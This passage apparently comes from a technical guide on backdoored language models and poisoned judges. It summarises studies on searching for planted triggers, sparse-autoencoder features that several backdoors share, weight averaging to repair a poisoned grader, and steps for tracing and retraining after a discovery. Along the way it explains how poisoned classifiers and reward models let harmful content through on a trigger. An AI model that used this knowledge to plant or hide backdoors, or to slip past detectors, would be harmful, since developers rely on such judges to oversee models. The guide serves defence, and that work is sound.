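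A change in a benchmark score can still be a clue that a model has a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models and compared their average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks with that of matching clean models. The averages stayed within about 2.5% of each other, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. They fell after one kind of attack and rose after two others. A developer would need a clean model trained in the same way to recognise such a shift, and these comparisons covered chat behaviour, not classifiers.

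### Searching for the trigger

ToxScreen mainly tests whether a defender can find a trigger directly. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of error to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and some are safety classifiers that learned to label harmful requests as safe when the requests contain a trigger.

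The simplest search was the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 random words and word fragments to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the words and fragments by how often they caused the error. That takes about 3.6 million runs of the model, which is practical for a small classifier that answers in one word.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In the search, it made safety classifiers built on three of the six base models pass between 83% and 100% of unsafe prompts, although the paper's summary table lists a maximum of only 70% for one of the three. Nothing stood out in this way in the matching clean models.

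These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates and added each candidate at the position used in training. They tested whether a defender could recognise the trigger without having to find it first. A defender who doesn't know the position would have to try several, and searching for a two-word phrase in the same way would take billions of runs.

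The search failed on a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, where 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. The real trigger ranked first, but its rank was uninformative because almost any added word changed the verdict. The classifier may have learned to treat any odd addition as a sign of safety. On another classifier, based on OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd because other words had a stronger effect.

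A classifier that lets harmful requests through when random words are added is unfit for use, whether or not anyone poisoned it. A developer can easily check for this weakness by adding a few dozen random words to harmful requests that the classifier normally blocks. If many of the requests then pass, the developer can withdraw the classifier without first finding the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step. None recovered a planted trigger. The methods found general jailbreaks instead, because those also produce the behavior the search targets.

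To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how much each candidate weakened the connection between the model's weights and its normal behaviour, such as refusing. Planted triggers tended to weaken it much more than ordinary jailbreaks did, and a cut-off on this measure removed most of the false positives. The paper defines the measure for refusals and sentiment, so its usefulness for a safety classifier's verdicts is less clear.

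Triggers based on a topic may be easier to find than secret phrases. One model learned a backdoor from phrases about a politician, and the names of other politicians then activated it up to 97% of the time. A tester who tries one example from each of many categories could therefore notice such a backdoor without guessing the attacker's exact words.

### Internal features that backdoors share

A defender wouldn't need to guess the trigger if different backdoors left the same traces inside a model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such traces. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and recorded which internal features differed most. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B.

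They then tested the five features on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misclassify the sentiment of film reviews, and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice. Stopping a backdoor that caused refusals required a different feature, and no feature stopped all four. Suppression worked least well on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where the best feature reduced success by 42%.

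Mahmoud and colleagues found that a detector trained on one backdoor could also recognise triggered prompts for others. Across six models, the chance that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random clean one ranged from 60% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

Even 80% is too low for a detector that has to screen every request. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector would catch only about 13% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. It could help a developer choose which requests to inspect, but an attacker whose request was caught could send another.

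The features were more useful during training. Blocking them while training on poisoned data reduced the success rate of one jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%, and of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to about 9%. In one of the weaker cases, the rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that caused refusals were also harder to prevent, probably because they use some of the same features as ordinary safety behaviour. That could be a problem for safety classifiers, which need to represent harm accurately.

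The researchers didn't test reward models, safety classifiers or model-based graders. The closest case was the film-review backdoor, where the model had to give a label. A developer can try the method on a judge if someone has published a sparse autoencoder for its base model. The developer should first check, on a deliberately poisoned copy, that the autoencoder's features still work after the base model has been trained as a judge.

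### Repairing a poisoned grader

Tong and colleagues tested three repairs on the grader whose backdoor gave top marks to 93.8% of the attacker's answers. The first averages the grader's weights with those of another grader built from the same base model. The second trains the grader further on clean data. The third leaves the weights unchanged and adds five worked examples, with reasons for each mark, to the prompt.

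| Repair | Answers given a 5 | Average mark | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Averaging two graders' weights | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |
| Further training on clean data | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |

Averaging did best on every measure. It brought the mean score for these answers down to 1.62, close to the unpoisoned grader's 1.51. After further training the mean was 2.79, so the trigger was still raising the attacker's scores by more than a point, although perfect scores were nearly as rare as after averaging. A developer who tested only for perfect scores would have missed most of the remaining damage.

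The repair worked even though the attacker had poisoned both graders. One marked single answers and the other compared pairs. If each grader's weights equal those of the base model plus a change from training, the average is

base model + ½(change in grader A) + ½(change in grader B).

Only half of the change that created each backdoor therefore remains, which may be too little for the backdoor to work. Ordinary grading ability could be better preserved because both graders learned it.

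These figures come from only 80 answers, so the true rate of top marks could be almost 4% even when none of the 80 received one. The rise in clean accuracy from 45.0% to 53.8% could easily be chance, although the fall to 25.0% is probably real. All three repairs reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to zero when the attacker had only partial access. The worked examples raised the weakest attack's success rate from 1.25% to 12.5%.

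Averaging takes so little compute that a developer can try it whenever they have a second judge with the same base model. But Tong and colleagues didn't test it on a reward model or on their poisoned safety classifier. Averaging would not remove a backdoor in the base model, because both judges would share it. It might also fail if both judges had learned the same backdoor from the same dataset, because the two changes would add up.

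Tong and colleagues rejected another common defence, which rewords each input to try to destroy the trigger. A grader is often supposed to assess style, so rewording an honest answer could unfairly change its mark. That objection is weaker for a safety classifier, since a harmful request should stay harmful when reworded.

Removing parts of the network is a less promising repair. In ToxScreen, removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of a backdoor against refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer cut it to 7%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Removing 90% of the network made a sentiment backdoor more effective and reduced the model's general ability to the level of guessing.

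### What to do after a discovery

A repair such as averaging is best used as a stopgap. If the developer still has the training data, retraining on a cleaned version is safer, because a repair may leave part of the fault in the judge.

To **withdraw the judge**, the developer should stop every training run that uses the reward model, or replace the safety classifier with an earlier version trained before the suspect data arrived. If no such version exists, a classifier from another supplier is better than none. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the operator can send all traffic to the second stage while the first is out of service. Someone should keep a copy of the poisoned weights, training files and logs, since the next steps depend on them. If the trigger is known, searching past traffic for it will show which accounts used it and what got through.

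**Tracing the source.** If the developer has found a poisoned sample, it can look up the source in the signed log. If it knows only the trigger, it can train copies of the judge on half of the data sources at a time and test each copy with the trigger. Four rounds of halving are enough to find a single poisoned source among 16. Each round needs several training runs to allow for chance. A backdoor that appears even in a copy trained on trusted data probably came from the base model.

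**The developer should retrain from the base model**, because further training of the poisoned judge could leave part of the backdoor in place, as it did in Tong and colleagues' test. Before retraining, the developer should correct false labels where possible and remove samples that nobody can verify. The new judge then has to pass the test that exposed the old one, as well as tests with variations on the trigger. Closing the route that the attacker used is just as important, because otherwise the same person can poison the next version.

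**Re-examine everything the judge affected.** This usually takes the longest, because the damage can spread well beyond the judge.

| Poisoned judge | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Policies trained with it, later policies that started from those, and training data that any of them wrote |
| Safety classifier | Harmful requests it passed, and any training data it filtered or labelled |
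| Model-based grader | Rankings, decisions based on them, and preference labels it produced |

A small attack on a reward model can badly affect the policy trained with it. Wu and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in a safety dataset to promote one answer. The policy trained with the resulting reward model chose that answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. The developer should test each policy with and without the trigger.

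Replacing the reward model doesn't repair a policy that the old one trained. In the earlier example of the drift penalty, a false preference worth 2 points raised a behaviour from 1% of answers to 36%. If the developer continues training that policy with a clean reward model that scores answers the same with or without the behaviour, the formula multiplies the behaviour's odds by exp(0), which is 1, so the share stays at 36%. To bring it back to 1%, the reward model would have to score answers with the behaviour 2 points lower. It is simpler to retrain from the last version of the policy that predates the poisoned reward model.
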